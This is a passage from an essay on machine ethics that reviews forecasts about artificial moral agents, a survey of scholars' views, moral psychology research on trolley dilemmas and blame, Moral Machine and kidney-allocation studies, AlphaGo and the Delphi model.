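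The contract killer example is a good answer to the question of blame, but Rubin was asking about character. People who hand over many decisions may lose the habit of making them, even if everyone agrees they are still responsible. This could happen with a simple program that advises nurses, so one can take the worry seriously without expecting anything like Čapek's robots.

### Allen's forecast

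Allen confidently asserted that within five to ten years, a period that ended at the close of 2021, no machine would be a moral patient ("nothing that we should have the least qualms about turning off") or a full moral agent. He also believed that engineers could implement a limited functional morality.

He seems to have been right on all three counts, though they are not equally impressive. Few people would say that any machine was a full moral agent in 2021. His claim about moral patients is harder to check, because there was no agreed test for which machines deserve our qualms. His claim about functional morality was a safe one, since the Andersons' adviser had existed since 2006, and it came true only on a small scale. Martinho, Poulsen and colleagues (2021), in *Perspectives about artificial moral agents*, wrote that such machines existed "only in laboratories", and gave the Andersons'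 GenEth and Winfield and Vanderelst's robot as examples.

Wallach was harsher in 2022, in a retrospective conversation with Allen on a Carnegie Council podcast. He said nobody had seriously tried to build a machine that could make moral judgments until Delphi, a program that gives verdicts on situations users type in. The Allen Institute for AI, which has no connection with Colin Allen, released Delphi in October 2021. Within weeks its makers added warnings that it was an experiment, not a moral adviser.

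Allen admitted on the podcast that he had underestimated another technology, speech recognition. *Moral Machines* had described it as poor, and soon afterwards Apple put the voice assistant Siri on the iPhone. He said he would not have predicted a mass-market product so quickly, though he still found Siri made a lot of errors.

He and his colleagues had set aside predictions that might deserve the label "science fiction", such as machines that people turn to for moral guidance. Less than twenty years later, *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) reported that people tend to credit language models with moral expertise and increasingly ask them for moral advice. The example no longer sounds fantastic, although these models do not walk and have not replaced friends or priests.

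Researchers now also study the question about moral patients that Allen declined to discuss. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), about 500 AI researchers rated emotions and self-awareness well above intelligence as grounds for moral consideration. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) collected forecasts from experts including the philosopher David Chalmers. Opinions and forecasts cannot show that any machine is a moral patient, and Allen made no prediction about 2025. But it would be odd to keep declining to discuss the question on the grounds that it is science fiction.

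### What fifty scholars thought

Martinho and colleagues studied what people who publish on the ethics of artificial intelligence think about artificial moral agents. They used Q-methodology, which groups people by how they rank the same set of statements.

The researchers collected 203 statements from 44 scholarly articles and 17 popular ones, and reduced them to 45. Each participant sorted these into eleven columns, from −5 (strongest disagreement) to +5 (strongest agreement). The end columns had room for only a few statements, so nobody could strongly agree with everything. Participants also commented on the statements they had put in the end columns.

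While ordinary factor analysis groups questions that people answer in similar ways, Q-methodology groups people who sort the statements in similar ways. The researchers combine each group's sorts into one typical arrangement, which they interpret as a perspective.

They invited 277 scholars who had at least one publication in the field. They found the first of these through their review of the literature, and found others by following up further articles and authors. Fifty scholars completed the survey between June and December 2020, a response rate of about 18%. Of these, 42 matched one of five perspectives closely enough to help define it:

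- *Machine ethics: the way forward* (13 scholars). Machines capable of ethical reasoning are unavoidable, and building them will help us understand morality. Designers should combine top-down and bottom-up methods.
- *Ethical verification: safe and sufficient* (9 scholars). Technological progress does not require artificial morality. People should check that machines are transparent, accountable and predictable, and not expect them to grasp moral principles.
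- *Morally uncertain machines* (8 scholars). Machines should be uncertain about morality, because one committed to the wrong principles might behave very badly. An advanced machine that was merely indifferent to human values could threaten our survival.
- *Human exceptionalism: machines cannot moralize* (9 scholars). Computers lack the understanding and the free will that moral agency requires.
- *Machine objectivism* (3 scholars). Machines could be better moral agents than humans because they are not irrational or emotional. Designers should rely on logic and not on what society prefers.

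Allen and Wallach would probably fit best in the first group. The table, taken from the supplement to *Perspectives about Artificial Moral Agents*, gives each perspective's score on six of the statements, which are shortened here.

| Statement | Way forward | Verification | Uncertain machines | Exceptionalism | Objectivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics cannot be reduced to an algorithm | −4 | +5 | −4 | +5 | −3 |
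| Existing moral theories do not permit creating moral machines | −5 | −3 | −5 | 0 | −4 |
| Programs have no free will, so they can never be independent moral agents | −5 | −3 | −5 | +4 | −5 |
| Machines need moral competence because nobody can know what they will do in new situations | +3 | +1 | +4 | +4 | +2 |
| Safety features, codes of conduct and limits on use are enough to stop machines hurting people | −4 | −2 | −5 | −4 | −3 |
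| There is a long way to go before machines can replace human judgment in difficult cases | +1 | +5 | +3 | +5 | +1 |

The scholars disagree most about the first statement, which is close to Dancy and McDowell's view of rules. One scholar in the first group replied that classical utilitarianism requires calculation, so at least one ethical system is computable. A scholar in the second group wrote that "we do not understand the cognitive processes of human morality", which is the pessimists' claim about explanatory knowledge.

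Martinho and colleagues found general agreement that developing such machines is permissible and that they are still a long way from replacing people in difficult cases. According to most perspectives, artificial intelligence will inevitably work in morally important situations, so either the machine or its designer must be morally competent, but the perspectives differed over which. According to every perspective except human exceptionalism, moral agency does not require free will. The researchers suspected that this result reflected who took part in the study, because a fair number of philosophers believe in a strong kind of free will.

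A score only shows where a statement ranks among the 45, and +1 is barely above the middle, so two of the five perspectives were lukewarm about the statement that there is a long way to go. The rejection of the idea that safety features are sufficient is firmer, and even the group whose name contains the words "safe and sufficient" shares it. This is awkward for critics who want safe machines instead of moral ones. No perspective ranked Ross's prima facie duties above the middle as a basis for machine ethics, although the Andersons had built their first medical adviser on such duties.

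The researchers suggested that views differ so much because hardly anyone has tried machine ethics as an applied ethic, shaped to the norms and expectations of a particular field. Hospitals and carmakers discuss the ethics of their own systems, while machine ethicists write about utilitarian or virtuous machines in general, which practitioners find futuristic. This suggestion is plausible and would explain why the label "science fiction" has lasted, but the survey did not test it. The scores could be explained at least as well by disagreements among the scholars about free will, understanding and whether ethics is computable. Philosophers were debating these questions long before robots existed.

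### What the survey cannot show

Q-methodology aims to find out which perspectives exist, not how common they are, so the study's count of 13 out of 42 does not show that 31% of such scholars favour machine ethics. The participants chose to take part, and more than four fifths of those invited did not finish, so the study may have missed some perspectives. It also did not sample engineers or the public. Adam Poulsen, who co-wrote the study, had already defended machine ethics in 2019.

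Small groups are also more sensitive to mistakes. A scholar in the first group accidentally placed the statement about indifferent machines at −5, and explained in a comment that it should have been +5. One such mistake matters little in a group of 13, but the machine objectivism group has only three people.

The choice of statements is a more serious limitation for the dispute between optimists and pessimists. None of the 45 is about how much we know about human moral judgment. A scholar could think that we know a lot about it and still deny that a computer could have moral judgment, or think that we know very little and still expect a machine to learn it.

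### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

Reiter, Norman and colleagues, in *Artificial Moral Agents* (2025), reviewed ten papers published between 2017 and 2024. Only one, by Formosa and Ryan, openly advocated developing artificial moral agents. Two opposed it, one by Amanda Sharkey and one by van Wynsberghe and Robbins, and the other seven were neutral. This sample understates support for developing them. A single reviewer chose the papers, partly by following citations, and gave priority to philosophical work over technical work. People who build such machines presumably tend to favour building them, and there are enough of these people that Krah and Tröschel published an updated survey of implementations, *Trends and challenges in machine ethics* (2026).

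Other researchers ask when people treat a machine as a moral agent, whether or not it is one. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) examined 36 studies and found that human-like behaviour and cultural context, among other things, can lead people to see moral agency in a machine. Few of the studies measured this directly, because a direct measure is very new, so the review also relied on signs such as whether people blamed the machine. Blame is weaker evidence, since people sometimes blame a car that will not start.

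In the largest of these reviews, *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Lazar and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models. Like Kilov and colleagues, they were concerned that these evaluations mostly check verdicts. Matching people's verdicts shows at most that a model has predictive knowledge.

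## What is known about human moral judgment?

When Allen denied that we have no clue about human moral judgment, he could already have cited a good deal of psychology, and there is much more now. Psychologists can predict many moral verdicts quite well and can partly explain how people reach them, though they disagree about the explanation. Experiments alone cannot show whether those verdicts are correct.

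### Rules that people cannot state

John Mikhail, a law professor at Georgetown University, compares moral judgment to grammar. People can hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to say which rule it breaks, and Mikhail thinks they also follow moral rules they cannot state. In his account, the mind first works out the structure of an action: what the agent did, what happened as a result, whom it helped or harmed, and which results were the agent's goal, a means to it or a side effect. It then applies rules much like legal ones, including a ban on intentionally harming people without their consent and the principle of double effect that Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote into their program.

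If Mikhail is right, verdicts should change when a death becomes a means instead of a side effect, even if the same number of people die. Marc Hauser, Mikhail and colleagues tested this online in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007). In two of their cases, a side track loops back to the main line before it reaches the five people. Ned can turn the train onto the loop, where a heavy man's body will stop it. Oscar can do the same, but a heavy object will stop the train, and a man happens to be standing in front of the object. About 55% of participants thought Ned's act was permissible, and about 72% thought Oscar's was.

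Most people who approved of turning the train but not of pushing a man off a bridge could not give an adequate reason for the difference. Mikhail would expect this, but people might also be unable to explain a verdict that came from a feeling. The means principle also seems too weak to explain the whole difference. It made a difference of 17 percentage points between Ned and Oscar, whereas nearly nine in ten people in the same study accepted turning the train in the ordinary case and only about one in ten accepted pushing the man. Many Labs 2 (2018), a large project that repeated well-known experiments, found a smaller but still very large gap, about 71% against 17%.

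### Alarm and calculation

Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks that a quick emotional reaction to certain kinds of violence competes with slower reasoning that usually compares costs and benefits. Pushing a man off a bridge triggers the emotional reaction, and most people follow it. Turning a switch hardly triggers it, so they compare the number of lives instead. Psychologists call a verdict "utilitarian" if it favours saving more people and "deontological" if it follows a norm such as the one against killing. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, applies these labels only to the verdicts, so someone can give a utilitarian verdict without having heard of utilitarianism.

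Greene and colleagues varied the bridge case in *Pushing moral buttons* (2009). 31% of participants approved when the agent pushed the man with his hands, 33% when he used a pole, and 63% when he dropped the man through a trapdoor with a distant switch. The man's body stops the train in all three versions, so the principle of double effect does not distinguish them. Mikhail can reply that pushing someone is an additional battery, but opening a trapdoor under someone probably is too. Approval seemed to depend on whether the agent used the force of his own muscles.

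Other evidence is less favourable to Greene. In a 2008 experiment, he and his colleagues gave people a distracting task while they judged dilemmas. The task slowed their utilitarian verdicts but not their deontological ones, as he had predicted. However, they gave just as many utilitarian verdicts as they did without it. In *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019), Bence Bago and Wim De Neys made people answer quickly while distracted and then let them think again. Most of those who ended with a utilitarian verdict had started with one. So counting lives can be as quick as any other reaction, and the division into fast feeling and slow calculation is too simple.

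A refusal to push is also hard to interpret. Someone may refuse because they think killing is wrong or because they would rather not act. The CNI model, named in the 2024 review's subtitle, separates these motives by comparing answers to dilemmas in which researchers vary the consequences and whether the moral norm requires action or inaction.

### How people assign blame

Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, studies how people judge someone who has done something wrong. Suppose a nurse has given a patient the wrong drug. In Malle's account, people first ask whether she caused the harm, and then whether she did it intentionally. If she did, they ask why, because a good reason may excuse her. If it was an accident, they ask instead whether it was her job to check the label and whether she had time to. In experiments where participants could ask for information before assigning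 blame, they tended to ask for it in roughly this order.

According to the account, people decide whether an act was intentional before they decide how much to blame the agent. Joshua Knobe, a philosopher, cast doubt on this in 2003 with a short story he showed people in a Manhattan park. The chairman of a company approves a profitable plan that he knows will harm the environment, and says he does not care. 82% of people said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the plan would help the environment and the chairman was just as indifferent, only 23% said he helped it intentionally. People's disapproval seems to have affected their view of his intentions.

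Malle and Steve Guglielmo replied in 2010 that Knobe had given people too few options. When participants could choose from several descriptions, including that the chairman had harmed the environment knowingly, very few said he had done it intentionally. This is a good reply about the word "intentionally", but the difference between people's responses to the two stories, which Many Labs 2 also found, still needs an explanation.

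### What people would agree to

The cognitive scientist Sydney Levine and her colleagues start from contractualism, the view that what is right depends on what people could agree to. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), they told participants about a lake where a new kind of hook catches more fish. The lake's fish can survive if a few people use the hook, but not if many do. Participants judged it less acceptable for one man to use the hook if many others also wanted to.

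Neither of the simpler theories predicts this. Suppose, for illustration, that the lake can support up to five people using the hook. The man's own use does no damage whether two people want the hook or ten do, so weighing the harm his act does gives the same answer in both cases. No rule forbids the hook in either case. But if everyone who wanted to use it did, two users would be harmless and ten would destroy the fish, and people seem to make this comparison.

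Levine and colleagues have also studied when people will break a rule. In one set of cases, a stranger offers a man up to a million dollars to damage his neighbour's property, with no time to ask the neighbour. People find this more acceptable when the offer is large and the damage small, as though they were working out whether the neighbour would have agreed in return for compensation. Levine and colleagues have since argued that rules and cost-benefit calculations are both shortcuts to the agreement people would reach if they had unlimited time to negotiate.

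This may be the most promising way to combine the theories, but it could easily fit any result, because a different shortcut can explain why people follow a rule or break it. The theory makes definite predictions only if it specifies in advance which shortcut people will use, as the model of the lake does for a small range of cases.

Mikhail and Greene therefore disagree about how to explain the same verdicts, while Malle's and Levine's theories mostly concern others. An engineer does not have to wait for them to settle the dispute. Researchers are well short of a full explanation, but they already know a good deal. Whatever the underlying process turns out to be, it clearly matters to people whether a death was a means or a side effect, whether the agent used force, whether a harm was intentional, whether someone could have prevented it, and what would happen if everyone did the same.

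### Forty million choices about driverless cars

The largest source of predictive knowledge is a website called the Moral Machine, which is unrelated to Allen and Wallach's book. In each session, visitors judged 13 dilemmas in which a driverless car could not avoid killing someone, choosing whether it should stay in its lane or swerve. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported about 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

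The dilemmas varied nine things at once, including the number of characters, their age and sex, and whether they were crossing legally. This allowed the researchers to estimate how much each mattered when the others varied at random. Young characters had a 49-point better chance of being spared than old ones. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People also had weaker preferences for sparing athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. (The published manuscript has one sentence that reverses the preference about fitness, but its clusters and later analyses treat the fit as the favoured group.)

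Visitors to the Moral Machine website volunteered, and they were probably younger and more interested in technology than most people. The website also left out uncertainty by telling them exactly who would die. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray pointed out in 2020 that it always made visitors choose whom to spare and never let them ask the car to treat everyone equally. When Bigman and Gray offered that option, most people chose it for features such as age and sex. Researchers can therefore use the Moral Machine data to predict how people will choose between a girl and an old man, but not to show that people want cars to consider age at all.

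### One choice worked through

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used about 15 million of these decisions to find out how complicated a formula has to be to predict them. Their basic model gives each kind of character a value and adds up the values on each side. It then applies a penalty to a side if the car would have to swerve to save it, and another if its pedestrians are crossing illegally. If the totals for the two sides are A and B, the probability that someone saves side A is:

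P(save A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(A − B))

Here e is about 2.718. When the totals are equal, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A pulls ahead.

In this example, the invented weights are 1.0 for a man, 0.2 for a dog, −0.5 for having to swerve and −0.8 for crossing illegally. The car is heading for a man who is crossing illegally, and it could swerve into a dog that is crossing legally. Saving the man scores 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and saving the dog scores 0.2. The difference is −0.5, so the probability of saving the man is 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or about 38%.

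The formula therefore predicts that most people would let the car kill the man. The real model made the same mistake. In one dilemma of this kind, it predicted that about 70% of people would kill the human, but only about 30% of the 2,541 people who faced the dilemma did.

Raising the man's value from 1.0 to 2.5 would fix this case but spoil others. With two men on one side and one on the other, ignoring swerving, the original weights give a difference of 1.0 and a 73% chance of saving the two. The higher value gives a difference of 2.5 and a 92% chance, which may be far too high. A better fix is to keep the man's value at 1.0 and add 1.5 to his side only when the other side has just animals. He then scores 1.2 against the dog's 0.2, which gives a 73% chance of saving him, and the prediction for two men against one does not change.

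This is an interaction between features, because how much being human counts depends on who else is in danger. Agrawal and colleagues added an interaction for humans against animals, then found that it needed an exception. In a follow-up experiment, people chose to save a criminal over a dog at rates 11% to 28% lower than for other humans. They also found that people were more lenient towards children crossing illegally without an adult, although one of the four differences they had predicted here was not statistically significant.

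They used a neural network to find these patterns. Researchers normally improve a model by looking at its largest errors, but in a dataset this large those errors are often flukes. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 people had apparently chosen to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% did so. The odd result did not distort the network's predictions, so the researchers looked for cases where their simple model's predictions differed from the network's, and added features to the simple model until the two performed about equally well.

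| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and crossing illegally | 63.0% |
| Values of the characters | 71.9% |
| Both | 75.6% |
| Both, with the added features and interactions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Predicting the majority's choice in every dilemma | 80.4% |

People disagree, so the last row is roughly the limit for any model that knows the dilemma but not who is answering. The formula with both kinds of feature already comes close to that limit. With 22 parameters, it does nearly as well as the network, which has more than three thousand. It also has the advantage that anyone can read its weights.

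Dancy could find some support here, because the rest of the case affects whether, and how much, being human counts in someone's favour. But the researchers could write down the exceptions, and there were not very many, as Dancy's opponents would expect. The Moral Machine has only 20 kinds of character, though, and real people differ in many more ways. The small gain from 75.6% to 76.8% is also a little misleading, because a formula can get one unusual kind of case badly wrong and still have a good average. A machine using that formula would act on the mistake when it met such a case.

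### Imaginary shocks and real ones

Nearly all this research uses imaginary situations. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* used dilemmas based on historical events, which participants found more realistic and engaging, but they still only had to read and answer. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn (2018) and two colleagues at Ghent University in Belgium staged a dilemma in a laboratory. A student saw five mice in one cage and one in another, both wired to a machine. In 20 seconds the five would receive a very painful shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but most students were not sure of that and felt very uncomfortable.

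Of the 192 students who faced the real cages, 16% did not press the button. Among 83 others who only imagined the situation, 34% said they would not. This is a problem for Greene's theory, which seems to predict that seeing real victims would arouse more emotion and therefore lead to more refusals. The students had also answered ten standard dilemmas beforehand. Their answers helped predict what people said they would do to imaginary mice, but not what they did to the real ones. The answers did predict how much the students doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt.

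Critics pointed out that finding a link in one group but not the other does not show that the groups differ. Bostyn (2019) conceded that the study was far too small to test this difference properly. Greene and Dillon Plunkett also objected that researchers use trolley problems to learn why the same person judges two cases differently, not to sort people into types. That is a fair defence of Greene's own experiments, but it does little to help anyone predict what a particular person will do.

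Bostyn's group later ran a larger test with people instead of mice. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), 794 participants decided whether two volunteers would receive painful but safe shocks or a third would receive one instead. Unlike in the mouse study, the shocks were real. Answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted the choices, so the 2018 finding of no link looks too pessimistic. Still, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

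The participants then watched the shocks and made the choice again with the same three people. About a third of them switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Bostyn adds that knowing someone's first choice did not help predict the second. This is compatible with two thirds choosing the same option twice. For example, if 80% of people choose one option in each round, and their second choice doesn't depend on their first, then 64% will choose it twice, 4% will choose the other option twice, and 32% will switch.

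Participants also gave reasons that the standard theories tend to leave out. One thought that the two volunteers at least had each other. Another did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim and preferred to leave it to fate. A model given only the number of people who would be hurt could not account for these reasons, or for who had been hurt last time.

People's answers can be a sound guide for machine ethics even when their behaviour differs. Bostyn recorded what people did, which may differ from what they thought was right. If someone says they would return a lost wallet and then keeps it, a designer would presumably want a machine to copy the answer. But the people who switched are harder to dismiss, because many of them did so for a moral reason.

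### The same patients, a different answer

People can also change their answers when nothing has happened in between. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Most choices were new each time, but six were repeated in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. The larger of the two studies included 52 participants who had answered enough questions.

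In one of the repeated cases, patient A would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependents and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had one dependent and had waited seven. They also differed in weight and in how much they would be able to work. Overall, 63% of the answers favoured A. A typical participant gave their own more common answer about 86% of the time, where the lowest possible score is 50%. The other two difficult cases had similar results. In the three easy cases, people were at least 99% consistent and almost all agreed with one another. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time in all six cases.

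People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual ones, so carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. They changed their minds more often when a formula fitted to their other answers gave the two patients similar scores. Much of the instability therefore comes from close calls, where it may not matter much which patient a program picks, as long as nobody mistakes the choice for a firm preference.

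The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, compared with 73% for models of two different people. Even models trained on the answers of an imaginary person who followed a fixed set of rules agreed only 89% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to identify the rules exactly. The method could therefore account for more than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions.

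*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers what a designer should do when people's answers about who should get a kidney change over time. The right response depends on why they changed. If someone was tired on Tuesday, it makes sense to average Tuesday's answers with her others. But if she thought it over on Wednesday and realised she had been unfair to childless patients, averaging would bring back a view she has rejected. The usual practice of asking people only once cannot distinguish these cases, and asking more often may not either, unless someone also asks why the answers changed.

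### Reasons that do not fit the formula

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney and why. Each participant thought aloud about three pairs of patients.

Standard models assume that each feature has a fixed weight and that every additional unit counts the same. Half of the participants used features in ways that do not fit these assumptions. One thought it mattered whether a patient had children but not how many, because losing a parent is terrible for one child or for two. Others counted time on the waiting list only after about five years, when they thought the danger of dialysis became serious. For another participant, waiting time mattered more when the patients were similar in other respects. Two said a patient's children mattered only if they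 were young.

Suppose a formula gives one point for each child. It then treats the difference between two children and one the same as the difference between one child and none. The participant who cared only whether there were any children would see no difference between two children and one, but an important difference between one and none. No weight on the number of children can reproduce both judgments, although a programmer who knew this could easily replace the number with a yes or no.

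Four of the 20 also changed their minds as they talked. One first said that a patient's ability to work should not matter, but later treated it as a sign of how good the patient's life would be. Six lacked confidence in some of their judgments, and some wanted information they did not have. Most said that weighing the features best described what they did, but they could not state the weights.

Keswani and colleagues infer that models should be personal and should allow for thresholds and interactions. This seems right if the aim is to reproduce how someone decides. But their evidence comes from interviews in which people described their own reasoning, and Hauser and Mikhail's participants were poor at explaining their verdicts. Some interviewees also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. When Boerstler and colleagues added the patients' actual values to their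 formula, alongside the differences between them, it fitted the answers hardly any better.

The two studies are compatible, because a formula can predict most of someone's answers without resembling their reasoning. Good predictions therefore don't necessarily explain how a person reaches a judgment. The difference also matters in practice. If someone cares whether a patient has children, but not how many, the formula will misjudge how they compare a patient who has no children with a patient who has one.

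### Agreement and disagreement across cultures

Some patterns appear nearly everywhere. Bago and colleagues (2022) repeated Greene's bridge experiments with more than 27,000 people in 45 countries. In every group of countries, people were less willing to sacrifice someone when doing so required physical force. Greene had also found that force mattered more when the agent intended to use the victim's body. Bago and colleagues found the same effect in Western countries, but their evidence from Eastern and Southern countries was inconclusive.

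In a separate study of 70,000 people in 42 countries, Awad and colleagues (2020) found the same order in every country. More people accepted turning the train (about 81% on average) than accepted using a man on a loop to stop it (72%), and fewest accepted pushing a man off the bridge (51%). The last figure is much higher than in the American studies, so the order of the verdicts varies less between countries than the percentages do. A machine that predicted the order correctly could still be wrong about what most people in a given country would accept.

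The Moral Machine data vary in similar ways. Awad and colleagues divided 130 countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern one, which includes much of Latin America. In poorer countries with weaker legal institutions, people were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues suggest that this is because people there are used to seeing others break rules, but the data show only a correlation.

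Malle's theory may be less universal than it seems from American experiments. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) compared ten societies, most of them small communities of farmers, herders or hunters. In some, whether someone had done harm intentionally made much less difference to how badly people judged the act, and on the Fijian island of Yasawa it made hardly any. People there may understand intentions perfectly well but give them less weight, so the theory could be right about which questions people can ask but not about how much the answers matter to them.

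Designers also cannot assume that people want machines to follow the standards they apply to one another. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) reviews experiments in which people blamed a human more for sacrificing one person to save several than for refusing to. When a machine made the choice, this difference disappeared or reversed. Even a designer who knew exactly how people judge human drivers would therefore still have to ask them how they judge self-driving cars.

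### Why a perfect forecast would not be enough

If psychologists overcame all these difficulties and could predict every verdict, their model would predict that people save the executive and let the homeless man die. It would also predict that people give an athlete, but not a fat man, the benefit of the doubt about whether he was crossing legally, as Agrawal and colleagues found in another follow-up experiment. Including these tendencies makes the model more accurate, but if they are prejudices, a machine that acted on the model would make worse moral decisions because of that accuracy.

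With more data, we would only know more precisely how common the preference for executives is. Rejecting that preference requires the moral judgment that a person's social status is no reason to save him. The German government's ethics commission on automated driving made a similar judgment in 2017 when it said that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues note that this clashes with one of the strongest preferences in their data. They conclude only that governments that follow the commission will have to explain themselves when a car kills a child, not that the commission was wrong.

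Greene thinks that explaining moral judgments can achieve more than predicting them. If people object to pushing a man mainly because it takes muscular force, and we agree that muscular force is morally irrelevant, then we have a reason to distrust the objection. Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the moral support for this conclusion comes entirely from the premise that force is irrelevant, which no experiment supports. He seems to be right. But psychology can reveal that a judgment depends on something we would be embarrassed to defend, and we might never have asked whether force matters if Greene had not shown that it affects us.

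### What agreement can do

Since nobody can look up the correct answer, designers often use agreement instead, as the Andersons did with their ethicists. A well-known argument for this goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. If 101 people judge a question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance, for example because they share a prejudice, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. If they all copied their opinion from the same source, the majority is no more likely to be right than one person.

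Agreement is good evidence only if there is reason to think people are fairly reliable on the question and have not all made the same mistake. The easy kidney cases probably meet this condition. Nearly everyone repeatedly chose the same patient, and the patients' prospects explain why. Agreement that survives discussion and includes the people who would lose by it deserves more trust than agreement among those who have nothing at stake. Almost all of Keswani's participants ruled out race, sex and religion without being asked, and they worried about fairness to the people such criteria would exclude.

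Bonnefon and colleagues discuss a proposal for combining the views of experts and the public:

- If both agree on the same answer, the machine should follow it.
- If the experts agree and the public is divided, it should follow the experts, and someone should explain their reasons to the public.
- If the experts agree and the public agrees on the opposite, the case is hard, and psychologists should find out whether the public's view rests on bias.
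- If the experts reasonably disagree and the public does not, it may be right to follow the public, but only after checking carefully for prejudice.

This approach is more cautious than taking a vote, and it gives psychologists a useful job. But it leans towards the experts, who get the benefit of the doubt in the hard case even though, as Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge, ethicists have biases too. It also depends on distinguishing prejudice from principle. Ethicists also disagree about whether a preference for saving children is a bias against the old or a reasonable concern for those who have lived the shortest time.

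The proposal does not cover cases where both groups are divided, and many decisions about kidneys are like this. The Andersons would keep machines out of these decisions, but a surgeon still has to give the kidney to somebody. People who disagree about the patients may agree on a procedure, such as drawing lots or giving the kidney to whoever has waited longest. A program could easily follow that procedure, and the losing patient would have less reason to complain of unfair treatment, even if the kidney should have gone to her.

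## Can a skill be built without being understood?

A program would need some moral judgment to choose between the patients, though not to draw lots. The pessimists' first premise is that nobody can build a program with moral judgment without understanding moral judgment. Engineers have since built machines with several skills that nobody could fully explain, so there is now some evidence on whether this premise is true.

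### Go

In his second reply to Dancy, Allen called Go "a hard nut to crack", much harder than chess. He thought it was an open question whether the methods available in 2011 could match the subtle judgments of the best players. The comparison fits Dancy's view of competence, because strong players often see that a move is right before they can say why.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. DeepMind's engineers built it without working out what such players know and writing that into the program. They trained a neural network to predict the moves of strong human players in about 30 million positions, then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. A second network learned to estimate who would win from a position. During a game, the program searched ahead, using the first network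 to pick promising moves and the second to help judge the positions they led to. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned only from games against itself. It won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee.

The engineers understood the rules of Go and a great deal about search and learning, but they did not need to be able to explain how Lee chooses his moves. The pessimists' premise is therefore false as a general claim about skills, and anyone who applies it to morality has to say why morality is different.

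The obvious reason is that Go has an agreed winner. The program could count the points at the end of each game and see whether its moves had worked, so it could learn from millions of games without anyone judging them. This is also how it overtook the people whose games it had copied. If two copies of a program act out a dispute between a doctor and a patient who refuses treatment, somebody still has to say which of them behaved better, however often they repeat it. A machine that learns morality from people's verdicts may avoid the mistakes that individuals make separately, but it has no final score to correct the mistakes they share.

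Go also shows the risk of not understanding what one has built. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported training a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on their team, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games. An ordinary club player would have seen the threat that KataGo missed. KataGo's makers did not know about the weakness because nobody could tell from the network what it had failed to learn.

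### Delphi, a network trained on verdicts

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI applied something like the first stage of AlphaGo's training to moral judgment. They trained Delphi, which they put online in 2021, to predict what people would say about everyday situations. (Wallach mistakenly credited it to OpenAI in his 2022 conversation with Allen.) *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of it.

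The training data, called the Commonsense Norm Bank, contain 1.7 million judgments. Most of the situations came from advice columns, short stories and Reddit forums, including one where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Crowdworkers, mostly white and educated Americans, supplied the judgments. The collection is less varied than its size suggests, because the researchers reworded many items as questions and turned others into their opposites.

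The researchers built Delphi from a language model that already answered common-sense questions, since moral judgments depend on ordinary facts. For example, judging whether it is acceptable to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing about electricity. The researchers did not give Delphi a moral theory. They compared their method to the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect people's judgments about many cases and look for the patterns behind them.

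Delphi handled the small differences that worried Dancy surprisingly well. Its verdict was that killing a bear is wrong, killing one to save a child is okay, and killing one to please a child is wrong. To test this ability, the researchers wrote 259 situations by adding details to simple actions. When a detail changed Delphi's verdict, the verdict always moved in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5% of cases it also moved by the right amount.

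Delphi's headline accuracy of 92.8% on unseen items is the average of two approval rates. Human raters accepted 91.2% of its short descriptions of situations, such as "good", "rude" or "understandable", and 94.3% of its yes-or-no answers to moral statements. On a stricter test that required sorting situations into good, neutral and bad, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels only 80.4% of the time.

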